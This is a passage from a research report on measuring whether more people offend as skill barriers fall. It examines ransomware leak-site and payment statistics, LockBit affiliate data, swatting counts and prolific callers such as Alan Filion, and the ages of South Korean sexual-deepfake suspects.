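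Some groups now skip encryption and only threaten to publish stolen data, so they don't need the ransomware developers' software. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes one that tricks lawyers by phone and email. "Lone wolves", who work without a group, accounted for 6 percent of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2026, as many as any named group.

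Collecting a ransom is also easier than using stolen bank passwords to take money from accounts. More than a quarter of the bitcoins that LockBit's victims sent to addresses in the leaked chats went directly from there to cryptocurrency exchanges.

### Five counts and their gaps

| Count | Recent figure | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with leak sites | 117, July to September 2026 | Misses groups without a site, and people can change a group's name |
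| Victims on those sites | 2,830, same months | Misses many victims who pay, and includes false and old claims |
| Affiliates | 194 at LockBit, February 2024 | Available only when police seize a service's records or a hacker leaks them |
| Incidents that US financial institutions report | 1,476 in 2024 | Probably misses most attacks in which nobody paid |
| Payments traced on blockchains | $820 million in 2025 | Misses payments to addresses that nobody has linked to ransomware |

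The number of groups is a poor guide to the number of offenders (N). Conti and KillSec would each count as one group, but Conti's leaked messages contained hundreds of aliases, while police have so far identified four suspected members of KillSec, which they shut down in 2026.

Several companies' counts of the victims listed on leak sites broadly agree. For the third quarter of 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives 2,830, a figure from the security company Check Point. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) gives 2,760, and *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) gives 2,627. All three counts start from the criminals' own claims, so their agreement doesn't show that the claims are true.

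The Dutch study by Meurs and colleagues found that leak sites and police reports can both miss most attacks, especially those on small companies. If beginners mainly attack small companies, these sources would miss much of the beginners' activity.

Financial institutions' reports don't rely on criminals' claims. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, received 7,395 reports about ransomware incidents from 2022 to 2024 (FinCEN, 2025). They concerned 4,194 incidents, so counting reports would overstate the number of incidents by 76 percent. FinCEN published figures of 1,512 incidents for 2023 and 1,476 for 2024, which leaves 1,206 for 2022.

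Blockchain estimates depend on how many of the criminals' addresses investigators know. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) started from two known addresses for one version of LockBit and found $158,709. US victims alone paid LockBit's users about $91 million between January 2020 and May 2023, according to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). The second figure is nearly 600 times the first, a gap that the difference in periods can hardly explain.

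### The figures for 2025 and 2026

Check Point's counts are the most recent series. The table combines figures from Pogorelec, Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026*, and Davison's *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (2026). Blank cells mark figures that none of these sources give.

| Quarter | Posted victims | Active groups | Top ten groups' share of victims |
|---|---|---|---|
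| Q1 2024 | 977 | | |
| Q4 2025 | 2,416 | | |
| Q1 2026 | 2,122 | More than 70 | 71% |
| Q2 2026 | | 91 | 58% |
| Q3 2026 | 2,830 | 117 | 49% |

The whole increase in posted victims between the first and third quarters of 2026 came from groups outside the top ten. The ten largest groups posted about 1,510 victims in the first quarter and 1,390 in the third, while the total for all other groups rose from about 620 to 1,440. Turnover among groups was also high. Of the 117 groups active in the third quarter, 51 had posted no victims in the second, and 42 of those were new to Check Point. By subtraction, 25 of the second quarter's 91 groups posted no victims in the third.

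Ransom payments have followed a different trend. Chainalysis traces them on blockchains, and its earlier figures appear in ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total traced payments | $1.1 billion | $892 million | $820 million |
| Median payment | | $12,738 | $59,556 |
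| Share of victims who paid | 72% | 64% | 28% |

The 8 percent fall in payments in 2025 may not be real. Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $813 million and raised it as it identified more addresses, and it expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million. The first estimate for 2025 was 1 percent higher than the first estimate for 2024. Over the same year, the number of victims that groups claimed on leak sites rose by 50 percent. Payments per claimed attack therefore fell by 33 to 39 percent, depending on which 2025 total one uses.

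Median payments vary widely between sources. Chainalysis's median for 2025 was about $60,000, Coveware's for the third quarter of 2026 was $400,000, and Sophos' *State of Ransomware Report 2026* (2026) gives $769,000, based on a survey. Coveware's data cover only victims who hire it, whereas Chainalysis's can include small payments that no consultant hears about. The trends also conflict. Chainalysis's median rose to nearly five times the previous year's figure, while Sophos's fell from $1 million. Coveware's median rose by 167 percent in one quarter while its average fell by 45 percent, so changes in the mix of cases can easily hide a trend.

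### LockBit's affiliates

The best evidence on individual attackers comes from LockBit's control panel, the website where affiliates prepared attacks and managed negotiations. Police led by Britain's National Crime Agency seized it in February 2024, and the agency published the following counts that May.

| Affiliates up to February 2024 | Number | Share of those registered |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 194 | 100% |
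| Built at least one attack | 148 | 76% |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 | 61% |
| Apparently received a ransom | 80 | 41% |

The number of offenders could be 194, 148 or 119, depending on what counts as offending. Of the 194, 114 apparently earned nothing, although the NCA said they had paid thousands to join. The service gave everyone the same software, so the software alone wasn't enough to make money. Some of the 114 may have lacked skill, but others may have joined recently, lost interest or been undercover researchers.

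LockBit reopened with a cheaper way to join, charging newcomers $777. In May 2025 a hacker leaked the new panel's database, which covered December 2024 to April 2025. Administrators had tagged 62 of its 75 accounts as "newbie" and 5 as "verified". The tags may describe users' standing with LockBit more than their skill. At least seven users seem to have come from the old panel, and one affiliate had brought a victim he had attacked while working for a rival.

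The database also shows why sign-up figures need care. It held 2,338 Bitcoin addresses for paying the $777 fee, but only 12 had received any money. Others may have paid in Monero, a currency that is harder to trace, but counting every address as a recruit would still have given a figure that was far too high.

The newcomers' results were poor. The panel contained 208 negotiation chats, in many of which the victim wrote nothing, and 19 payment addresses from the chats had received money. The 16 ransoms with a visible split came to about 3.4 bitcoins in total, an average of roughly $22,000 each at the exchange rate in Castaño and colleagues' paper. Three more of the group's own addresses received 4.3 bitcoins that the researchers couldn't connect to a chat. If this was also the group's usual one-fifth share, the three ransoms totalled about 22 bitcoins, over six times as much as the 16 combined.

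Takings across all 208 chats averaged about $13,000 per victim, even with those three included. LockBit's earlier US attacks averaged $53,000. Payments in Monero would narrow the gap, and affiliates offered discounts of around 20 percent for using it.

LockBit's lower entry price was followed by many new accounts and small takings, roughly as the threshold model predicts. But the police operation had also damaged LockBit's reputation, and governments had imposed sanctions on some of its members, which gave victims another reason not to pay. Skilled affiliates could join a rival instead. The newcomers may have earned little because they were beginners, or because victims were less willing to pay LockBit.

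### Leaked source code and builders

Once ransomware leaks, anyone can use it without applying to a service that might turn them away. In September 2021 somebody published the source code of the Babuk ransomware. LockBit's builder leaked a year later, apparently after a dispute with a developer. The builder is a program that produces a ready-to-use copy of the ransomware with whatever ransom note the user wants.

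Offenders used both Babuk's code and the leaked LockBit builder. In 2023 the security company SentinelOne identified ten ransomware families that used Babuk's code to attack a type of VMware server. Kaspersky, another security company, traced 312 of 396 LockBit samples to the leaked builder that year, and 77 samples had ransom notes that didn't mention LockBit. Some people were evidently using the software without joining the service. But sample counts don't measure the number of offenders, and experienced groups can also use free code to save work.

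FinCEN's figures allow a crude test of whether the LockBit leak produced a wave of successful beginners, which should have lowered the average payment per incident. Between 2022 and 2023, US incidents rose by 25 percent and total payments by 77 percent, so the average rose by about 41 percent. But beginners whom nobody paid would mostly be missing from these data, and with only one year before the leak and one after, other causes could have hidden an effect in either direction.

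No peer-reviewed study appears to have estimated how many attacks or groups either leak added. Babuk is the better case to study because its code was especially useful against VMware servers. Researchers could compare attacks on those servers with attacks on ordinary Windows computers before and after September 2021. They might be able to use the Dutch police reports for this, if these record which system the attackers locked.

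The leaks probably had a modest effect. Malware already sold for a few dollars on the anonymous markets that van Wegberg and colleagues studied, and affiliates could get better software in return for a share of the ransom. The leaks removed the developers' commission and their power to reject applicants, but didn't help anyone break into a network.

### KillSec

On September 30, 2026, police took control of the leak site of KillSec, a ransomware group active since about 2024. Investigators suspect a 16-year-old of being its administrator and main operator. Europol also described a suspected developer who turned 18 that August, a suspected negotiator and a suspected affiliate, according to Albanian Daily News' *Teenager Suspected of Leading KillSec Ransomware Group as Law Enforcement Seizes Servers* (2026). Police have arrested three people and are still looking for other members.

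KillSec sold ransomware as a service as well as attacking companies itself. The security company Halcyon described it as one of the cheapest ransomware services and usable by criminals with limited technical skill (cited in Reddick, 2026, *Police disrupt KillSec ransomware, arrest suspected teenage leader*). If the suspected teenager did lead KillSec, running such a service no longer takes an experienced criminal organisation, though one case can't show how common this is.

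It is also not yet clear how many people carried out the attacks. Eurojust's *Teenagers suspected of leading ransomware group arrested during international operation* attributes almost 1,000 attacks to the group, while Europol counts around 500 as successful so far. If the four suspects had worked alone, they would have averaged about 250 attacks each, but customers may have carried out most of them. The five servers that police took control of may contain the account records needed to find out.

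Investigators also found that the group used AI to build and maintain its infrastructure and to find potential victims. Europol hasn't said how much of this work the suspects could have done without AI, so the case provides no estimate of uplift. Many of KillSec's attacks targeted badly secured cloud storage, which may have required less skill than taking over a company's whole network.

### More attackers, or fewer victims paying?

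If unskilled people were joining in, one would expect more groups, more posted victims and less money taken per attack. Several other explanations predict some of the same changes.

Groups mostly post victims who refuse to pay, so posts can rise without any additional attacks if more victims refuse, a possibility raised in SANS's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less*. If groups posted every victim who refused and nobody else, the relationship would be:

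**Posted victims = attacks × (1 − share of victims who pay)**

Chainalysis's figures show that the share of victims refusing to pay doubled from 36 percent in 2024 to 72 percent in 2025. If the number of attacks had stayed the same, the number of leak-site posts would also have doubled. Posts rose by only half, which would mean that attacks fell by a quarter.

Coveware's figures lead to a very different conclusion. It reported that 28 percent of its clients paid in early 2024 and just over 20 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The share refusing therefore rose from 72 to about 80 percent. That would increase posts by about a tenth, but they nearly tripled. Coveware's figures seem more reliable here because the company knows whether its clients paid. Chainalysis links its record-low payment rate to the surge in claims, which suggests that it divides payments by claims. If so, false claims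 would inflate the apparent share of victims refusing. The share of GuidePoint's clients that paid did fall quickly, from 50 percent to just under 21 percent in a year, but the latest quarterly figure represents only about six of 29 clients.

One reason companies refuse to pay is that better backups let them restore their files without the attacker's key. Better backups can explain lower ransom income, but they don't directly explain why there are more groups. They could also raise offending frequency (f) if attackers need more victims to earn the same income. The 2025 figures are consistent with the same people attacking 50 percent more companies for the same total income.

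False and recycled claims inflate the counts. The incident response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied them from other groups' sites. Pogorelec reports that the group DeadLock posted most of its victims in a single batch in July 2026, apparently from older cases. New groups have a particular reason to exaggerate because they have no reputation. But for false claims to explain the entire rise in 2025, a third of that year's claims would have to be false even if every 2024 claim was true. That seems too many, though nobody has published an audit.

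Police action can split a large group into several small ones without increasing N. LockBit's affiliates scattered, and the group fell from first place to 35th in a year in the ranking in Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025*. But this happened too early to explain the latest rise in the number of groups. Two years after the seizure, the top ten groups still had 71 percent of victims, and LockBit had briefly recovered to fourth place. The number of groups then grew by perhaps 60 percent in six months. Later arrests and quarrels may have split other groups, but splitting alone wouldn't have raised the number of posted victims by a third.

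Entry by new offenders fits the growth outside the top ten better. Still, those 107 smaller groups averaged 13 or 14 posted victims in three months, which is a lot for beginners working alone. Many were probably experienced affiliates under new names, or groups with several members. The higher median payment doesn't count against entry, because it covers only victims who paid. If most entrants earn nothing, as at LockBit, they don't affect the median.

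Ransom revenue probably fell mostly because fewer victims paid, while the additional groups look like a mix of existing offenders regrouping and new offenders entering. Unskilled newcomers who can't restore files may also have contributed to the fall, because they give later victims a reason to refuse to pay. Some of LockBit's victims complained that their files stayed locked after they had paid.

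Counting the wallets that receive the affiliates' share would be a better test of whether new offenders are entering than counting groups. Chainalysis can already recognise some attackers who work with several groups by how they launder money. If it published how many affiliates were paid each year, and how many of those had never been paid before, affiliates who had moved to a new group would appear as old wallets and new entrants as new ones. The count would still miss affiliates who never earned anything, who were the majority at LockBit.

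## Swatting

Swatting, like making fake sexual images, has few bottlenecks besides skill, so a lower skill barrier could bring in new offenders quickly. It is hard to tell whether this has happened, because for years nobody counted swatting calls across the United States, and because one person can make hundreds of them.

The definition has also widened. The FBI's *Threat Actors Use "Swatting" to Target Victims Nationwide*, published in April 2025, described swatting as hoax calls or reports to emergency services, meant to draw a large police response. An August 2026 update added hoaxes phoned to public places and private homes. It also described a shift from private victims, whom the caller often dislikes, to schools, hospitals, government buildings and other institutions. A bomb threat phoned to a school office now fits the definition even if the caller never contacts the police, so the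 new wording would give a higher count for the same calls.

### What made the calls easier

Internet calling and false caller ID help swatters stay anonymous, synthetic speech can disguise their voices, and home addresses published online help them find a target. Some people make the calls for a fee, so their customers need no skill.

The Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) surveyed 766 people who work in emergency communications. Of these, 549 named false caller ID as an obstacle to checking calls, and 466 named internet calling. The report also counts 262 encounters with AI-generated voices. That number is less certain because call handlers apparently identified the voices by ear, from signs such as a flat or robotic tone, and a person reading from a script can sound the same.

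Internet calling and false caller ID mostly help a person make many calls to many places without getting caught, so they could raise f, the number of calls per offender, more than N, the number of offenders. Callers for hire make N harder to define. When a hundred customers pay the same caller, N is 1 if only the caller counts as an offender and 101 if the customers count too.

### An offence without a category

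Swatting isn't a specific federal crime, and local police may file it as a false police report, according to Governing. The Arkansas Department of Public Safety's *Bomb / Terroristic Threats* classifies phoned bomb threats as intimidation, along with many other kinds of threat. Call centres use labels such as "false alarm" or "misuse of emergency lines", according to the Public Safety Threat Alliance.

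Some calls may be missing from the national data. According to the FBI's *UCR Program Quarterly* (2025), police previously could not mark an incident as unfounded in the national crime reporting system and had to delete it instead. If they had entered a hoax as the shooting the caller described, deleting it could have removed the call's only record in that data.

The FBI intends to add swatting to that system as a Group A offence, so police would report every known incident, not just arrests. In October 2025 the change was still being planned, with more work due in 2026. If swatting gets into the technical specifications planned for 2027, police agencies will have until 2031 to adopt them. The national count would then rise for several years just because more agencies had the category. To avoid this, researchers could follow only the agencies that had the category throughout the period studied.

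New Jersey law, as published by New Jersey Courts, requires police to report the number and nature of false-alarm offences every year, though these include more than swatting. The most relevant federal proposal of 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Swatting Registry Best Practices Act of 2025* (2026), would have the Attorney General issue guidance on voluntary registries of addresses at risk. It defines swatting but doesn't require anyone to count incidents. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9887 (119th) Legislative Design* lists the bill as introduced on July 22, 2026 and referred to the House Judiciary Committee.

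### What the available counts can support

Kevin Kolbye, a former FBI agent, estimated that there were about 400 swatting incidents in 2011 and more than 1,000 in 2019. Fox News points out that nobody officially tracked the calls in those years, so the estimate can't come from a national count. It may give the right order of magnitude, but it is a poor basis for calculating a growth rate. The registry bill's sponsors were still quoting it in July 2026, in *Walkinshaw, Lee Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Families & First Responders*, from Rep. Walkinshaw's office.

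The FBI opened a national swatting database on May 1, 2023. Participation was voluntary and open to any police agency with access to the FBI's online portal (FBI, 2023). Hundreds of agencies supported the project (Stars and Stripes, 2023). By comparison, more than 16,000 sent the FBI hate crime data in 2024. The reported total was 129 incidents by the end of June (Barr, 2023), more than 300 by September (Rep. Kustoff's office), and more than 550 by about the end of the year (The Week).

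The average since the launch was between 60 and 70 incidents a month on each date, although these numbers look like a surge because a running total can only go up. If more agencies joined over that time, the number per agency may have fallen. The FBI declined to release its total for 2024, according to The Center Square's *FBI Won’t Provide Number of Swatting Call Incidents for 2024* (2025), so the series stops early.

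School data suggest that the FBI's database missed many swatting incidents. David Riedman's K-12 School Shooting Database recorded at least 723 hoaxes at schools in 2023, according to Campus Safety's *School Swatting Threats* (2024). That averages roughly 480 every eight months, compared with the FBI's 550 for all types of target. Many incidents probably never reached the FBI, because it is hard to believe that almost nobody was swatting private homes.

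The best evidence of a real increase comes from the Educator's School Safety Network's *Swatting incidents in American Schools*, which collects news reports. It counted 69 false reports of violence in the 2018–19 school year and 446 in 2022–23. Their share of all the violent incidents it found rose from 18.4 to 63.8 percent, which implies that the number of other incidents fell from about 306 to 253. Journalists evidently weren't reporting every kind of school incident more often. They may have covered hoaxes more once these became a national story, but it would take a big change in coverage to explain a sixfold rise.

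Illinois State Police counts of swatting incidents rose even faster, from 19 in 2021 to 59 in 2022 and 181 in 2023, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Illinois swatting calls three times higher in 2023 than in 2022*. The counts come from incidents that other agencies reported to the state police, so some of the growth may be due to better reporting.

The Public Safety Threat Alliance's survey, which closed in January 2026, gives the most recent figures. Over the previous year, 473 respondents had one to five incidents, 100 had six to ten, and 68 had more than ten. Adding up the lowest number in each band gives a total of at least 1,821 incidents. But APCO International's *Understanding the Growing Threat of Swatting and Its Impact on Emergency Response* makes clear that the respondents were individual professionals, so two people from the same centre would count its incidents twice. Comparing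 this total with Kolbye's 1,000 for 2019 wouldn't show a trend, because the methods are entirely different.

### Four hundred calls

Even a perfect count of swatting calls would leave the number of offenders (N) unknown. A country with 400 swatting incidents in a year could have 400 offenders who each made one call, or 101 offenders, one of whom made 300 calls while the others made one each.

| | 400 people, one call each | One person makes 300 calls |
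|---|---|---|
| Offenders, N | 400 | 101 |
| Average calls per offender, f | 1 | About 4 |
| Share of calls by the most active offender | 0.25% | 75% |
| Calls prevented by arresting that person on January 1 | 1 | 300 |
| Typical variation in the yearly total (standard deviation) | 20 | 300 |

The second version is an extreme case of concentration, in which a small share of offenders commits a large share of offences. The average is four calls per person, but nobody made four calls. An investigation that starts from a randomly chosen incident has a 75 percent chance of leading to the prolific caller, while arresting one of the other 100 people would prevent only one call.

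The last row matters most for anyone trying to read a trend. Assume that offenders of each type turn up independently, and that their numbers vary by chance around the same averages every year. Then

**Variance of the yearly total ÷ its average = sum of each offender's calls squared ÷ total calls**

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. In the first version, the ratio of the variance to the average is 400/400, or 1, as it is for any count of independent single events. In the second, it is (300² + 100)/400, or about 225. The second count is overdispersed, meaning that its variance is larger than its average, and the usual margins of error, which are based on a ratio of 1, are far too narrow for it.

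With an average of one prolific caller a year, about 37 percent of years would have none and a total near 100. Another 37 percent would have one and a total near 400, and the rest would have at least two and a total near 700 or higher. The total would rise by roughly 300 or more from one year to the next about a third of the time, even if the tools, the skill barrier and the number of people inclined to offend stayed the same.

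The share committed by the top offenders is the more direct measure, but calculating it requires knowing who made which calls. Overdispersion is easier to detect because it requires only counts by week or by place. The survey clearly shows it. Of the 706 respondents who could give a number, 65 had no incidents. If incidents had fallen on all respondents at random at the same average rate, 65 with none would imply an average of about 2.4 each, and about 25 respondents would have reported six or more. In fact, 168 did. Prolific callers could produce this pattern, but so could differences in call centre size, since a centre serving millions of people will get more hoaxes than one serving a small county.

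Local police can't easily tell when a few people are making many of the calls. In Indiana, Fort Wayne had about six swatting reports in 2025, while police in Evansville and South Bend had little or no experience of swatting, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *State lawmakers are hopeful their proactive measures will keep ‘swatting’ at bay*. If one person calls 300 towns once each, the police in each town record only one incident. Unless someone combines those records, the second version of the example looks the same as the first.

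### Alan Filion

Alan Filion, a teenager from Lancaster, California, made more than 375 swatting and threat calls between about August 2022 and January 2024, according to the plea agreement summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*. His targets included religious institutions, schools, universities, government officials and private individuals across the country. He pleaded guilty to four counts of making interstate threats (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Teenager Pleads Guilty in Florida to Making Hundreds of ‘Swatting’ Calls*) and was sentenced in February 2025, aged 18, to four years in prison. His case would therefore add four offences to a dataset of convictions but might add more than 375 to a dataset of calls.

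That is an average of about 21 calls a month. At that rate, Filion would have made about 170 calls during the first eight months of the FBI's database, equal to nearly a third of its 550 entries. Some of those calls will not have reached the database, so his true share is probably lower. In Illinois, incidents rose by 122 between 2022 and 2023, which equals about six months of calls at Filion's rate. One person could have caused an increase that small, though there is no sign that Filion did.

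The rise in false reports at schools is harder to attribute to one prolific caller. Even if every call Filion made during the 2022–23 school year went to a school, excluding those calls would still leave at least three times as many false reports as in 2018–19. Other prolific callers could account for the remaining increase, so this doesn't prove that the number of offenders tripled.

Filion's calls ended in January 2024, so comparing hoaxes before and after gives a rough idea of the effect of removing one person. The K-12 School Shooting Database recorded about 60 hoaxes a month in 2023 and 24 a month from January 1 to March 4, 2024. Filion averaged 21 calls a month, so his absence could explain at most about three-fifths of the drop, and only if all his calls had been to schools. Some of the rest may be seasonal or due to incidents that Riedman had not yet added to the database.

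### The university calls of 2025

In August 2025, callers falsely reported active shooters at about a dozen American universities and colleges. The Public Safety Threat Alliance attributes ten of these hoaxes to a group called Purgatory, though the intelligence report it cites calls the group only "very likely" responsible. The FBI's 2026 announcement describes recent hoaxes against institutions as part of a larger coordinated effort, but doesn't name a group or estimate how many people were involved.

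It is better to count a coordinated wave once when looking for a trend in offenders, because treating these dozen calls as independent events would overstate how much evidence they provide about the number of offenders. Every call should still be counted when measuring harm, since each campus was locked down and had armed police respond.

The FBI also warns that news coverage can inspire copycats. Copycats would add to the number of offenders, but those who could have made the same call years earlier and hadn't thought of it wouldn't be entrants in the sense used here. A wave that starts with one group and continues with copycats would also make the counts more overdispersed.

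A rise of a few hundred recorded calls is weak evidence that more people are swatting. A rise of several thousand would be stronger evidence, because one person can make only a limited number of calls. That limit is high, though. Seven or eight people as active as Filion could produce all 1,821 incidents implied by the survey.

### Linking the calls

The missing information is which calls came from the same person. The simplest way to link calls is by phone number. In February 2026 a caller falsely confessed to a shooting at the home of a gaming company employee who had been a target before. The Public Safety Threat Alliance reports that a police department in another state received a similar call from the same number. But callers can change numbers easily, so matching by number will miss many links. If investigators linked only half of the prolific caller's 300 calls in the example, they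 would count 251 offenders instead of 101.

Voice recordings could link calls from different numbers, but this will become less reliable as synthetic voices spread. Analysts could overcount offenders when one person uses several voices, or undercount them when several people use the same off-the-shelf voice. Payment records can identify customers who paid someone else to make a call, whom phone numbers and voices would not reveal. They would also show whether ten calls by one hired caller were ordered by one customer or ten.

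Most of this requires agencies to pool their records. Only 152 of the survey's 766 respondents said they notify the FBI of incidents, while 445 wanted a single national database. If such a database linked calls made by the same person, it could show how many callers each year were new, as payment records could for ransomware affiliates. The linking method would have to stay the same from year to year, because better matching would merge callers who had previously looked separate and make the number of offenders appear to fall.

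## Who the new offenders are

A lower skill barrier may change what kind of people offend as well as how many. New offenders might be younger and less skilled than established ones. South Korea is a good place to check their ages, because its police have published the ages of suspects in sexual deepfake cases for every year since 2021.

### The ages of South Korean suspects

The figures up to 2023 come from *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a report on sexual deepfakes in Gyeonggi Province. Those for 2024 and early 2025 come from three articles in The Asia Business Daily, a Korean newspaper: *Rapid Increase in Deepfake Sexual Crimes*, *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers* and *Police Arrest 963 for Deepfake Sexual Crimes*. The last two rows use *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (Financial News, 2025) and *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰,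 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거* (김, 2026). Blank cells mark figures that these sources don't give.

| Period | Reported cases | Suspects | Teenagers among suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 156 | 78 | 65.4% |
| 2022 | 160 | 85 | 61.2% |
| 2023 | 180 | 120 | 75.8% |
| January to July 2024 | 297 | 178 | 73.6% |
| January to November 2024 | About 1,090 | 573 | 80.8% |
| August 28, 2024 to March 31, 2025 | | 963 | 69.5% |
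| November 2024 to October 2025 | 1,827 | 1,438 | About 62% |
| November 17, 2025 to October 31, 2026 | 1,168 | | 59% |

Some of the periods overlap, and the definition changes. The row for the year to October 2025 includes sexual images of children made with deepfake tools, while the last row seems to cover only the separate offence of making or spreading false sexual videos.

Most suspects were teenagers even in 2021 and 2022, when police identified only about 80 people a year. Teenagers' share of suspects peaked at about 81 percent in 2024 and then fell back to roughly where it started. Between 2023 and the year to October 2025, the number of teenage suspects rose tenfold, from 91 to 895, and the number of older suspects 19-fold, from 29 to 543. The wider definition explains some of both increases. Even so, these figures do not show that offenders as a group became younger as the tools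 improved.

News reports often confuse deepfake suspects with suspects in all online sex crimes. The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* first reports that police caught 3,557 people for all such crimes in the year to October 2025, then that nearly 62 percent of deepfake suspects were teenagers. A reader could wrongly apply that share to the total and conclude that police had caught 2,200 teenagers over deepfakes, more than twice the real number. Teenagers made up 47.6 percent of all 3,557 suspects. In the next crackdown, they made up 46.9 percent of the first 1,506 suspects, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content*, and 44 percent of the 3,430 caught by the end of October 2026.

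Some reports also confuse cases with suspects. *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by South Korean teens nearly double* (Yoon, 2025) reports that deepfake crime rose from 52 cases in 2022 to 548 in 2024. But 52 is the number of teenage suspects in 2022, so 548 is probably a count of teenage suspects too.

### What the 2024 crackdown did to the figures

In August 2024, news spread of Telegram chat rooms where members shared sexual deepfakes of people they knew, and a list of possibly affected schools circulated online. Police began a special crackdown on August 28. Reports averaged 1.85 a day from January until the crackdown and 6.98 a day over the next three months.

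The Asia Business Daily gives 649 as the number of reports from January to November, but police had already received 812 by late September, according to The Korea Times' *387 apprehended for deepfake sex crimes this year, 80% teenagers* (2024). At 6.98 a day, 649 reports take 93 days, so the number almost certainly covers only the crackdown. Combining the published totals gives a more detailed picture:

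| Period in 2024 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 to July 31 | 297 | 1.4 |
| August 1 to 27 | 148 | 5.5 |
| August 28 to September 25 | 367 | 12.7 |
| September 26 to about November 28 | 282 | 4.4 |

Reports were already rising before the crackdown, presumably because of the news. Victims and schools were probably discovering and reporting images that already existed, since offending is unlikely to have risen ninefold between July and September and then dropped by two-thirds in the autumn. Two graduates of Seoul National University, for example, had been making deepfakes of fellow students since July 2021. But reports didn't return to 1.4 a day, and in the year to October 2025 they averaged five a day under the wider definition. Either offending had grown, or people had become permanently more willing to report it.

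The crackdown probably changed the ages of suspects as well as their number. The education ministry asked schools to report cases, and by September 6 it had counted 434, of which 350 had gone to the police. If police recorded each of the 350 as a report, schools supplied at least 43 percent of all reports received by September 25. The suspects in cases that come through schools are likely to be pupils. Between August 26 and 30, police identified 33 suspects, 31 of them teenagers.

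From August to November 2024, police caught 395 suspects, of whom 84 percent were teenagers. From December to March, they caught about 570, and the teenage share fell to about 59 percent. The later figures come from subtracting one published total from another, and are approximate because the calculation treats everyone caught in August as part of the crackdown.

One likely reason for the drop is a change in the law in October 2024. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that someone who made a deepfake meant to distribute it, and buying, keeping or watching one became a crime. Later changes that year let police work undercover in cases with adult victims. These measures expose people whom no classmate would report. In the latest crackdown, police caught a man in his twenties who had sold deepfakes made from customers' photographs, and then 112 of his buyers. The suspects in that one investigation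 equalled 8 percent of the previous year's total. 김 doesn't give the buyers' ages, but if most were adults, a few such cases could noticeably lower the teenage share.

School holidays may also have reduced reports about pupils that winter, though holidays can't explain why the share stayed near 60 percent for the next year and a half. Police officers assigned to schools taught pupils about deepfakes when the new term began. These lessons could have raised or lowered the figures, since they may deter some pupils from offending and encourage others to report.

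Police recorded 26 percent fewer deepfake cases in the first ten months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and credited tougher penalties and the government's response. But The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) reports that the media regulator had more than 17,000 videos up for review by August, already more than in all of 2025. Fewer people may have been making more videos each, or the regulator may have become better at finding videos.

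### Why arrests exaggerate the share of beginners

Arrest records overrepresent whoever is easiest to catch. Lauer and Hadero (2023), in *‘Performance crime’ on TikTok and YouTube is driving up car thefts*, report criminologists' warning that teenagers' apparent role in the Kia and Hyundai thefts may be inflated for this reason. The size of the distortion follows from a simple relation:

**Teenagers per adult among arrests = teenagers per adult among offenders × (teenagers' arrest risk ÷ adults' arrest risk)**

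In this invented example, 10,000 teenagers and 10,000 adults offend throughout, and only the chance of getting caught changes.

| | Teenagers arrested | Adults arrested | Teenage share of arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police catch 6% of teenagers and 2% of adults | 600 | 200 | 75% |
| Schools start reporting pupils, and police catch 12% of teenagers | 1,200 | 200 | 86% |
| School reports subside and undercover work begins, so police catch 6% of teenagers and 4% of adults | 600 | 400 | 60% |

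Teenagers' share of arrests rises from 75 to 86 percent and then falls to 60, much as it did in South Korea, even though teenagers remain exactly half of all offenders. We therefore can't rule out from the police figures that the Korean mix of offenders was stable, though this doesn't prove that it was. If teenagers were three times as likely as adults to be caught in the year to October 2025, their 62 percent share in the records would correspond to a true share of about 35 percent.

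The bias can also run the other way, because frequent offenders give police more chances to catch them. A teenager who makes one image with a 6 percent chance of being caught is less likely to be caught than an adult who makes 20 with a 1 percent risk each time, which adds up to an overall risk of 18 percent. But some prolific adults avoid arrest for years. *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* (Jung, 2026) reports the September 2026 arrest of an officer from a Seoul police station who had allegedly made more than 400 deepfakes of people he knew over more than two years.

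Court records have the opposite age bias. 백 and 박 describe a study by 조혜민 (2025) of 152 judgments in sexual deepfake cases, in which only 15.9 percent of offenders were identifiable as teenagers. Judgments often don't state a defendant's age, and many young suspects go through the juvenile system instead of an ordinary criminal court. A researcher could therefore put the teenage share at 81 percent using police data or 16 percent using court records.

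Police said that four-fifths of deepfake suspects in 2024 were teenagers, but of the 1,807 people whom the national support centre helped over deepfakes that year, 46 percent were teenagers or younger and nearly all the rest were adults. Teenagers may have targeted many adults, including celebrities and teachers, but it seems at least as likely that police were missing adult offenders. The centre's clients aren't a random sample either, since they had to know about the images and ask for help.

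### Data that don't depend on an arrest

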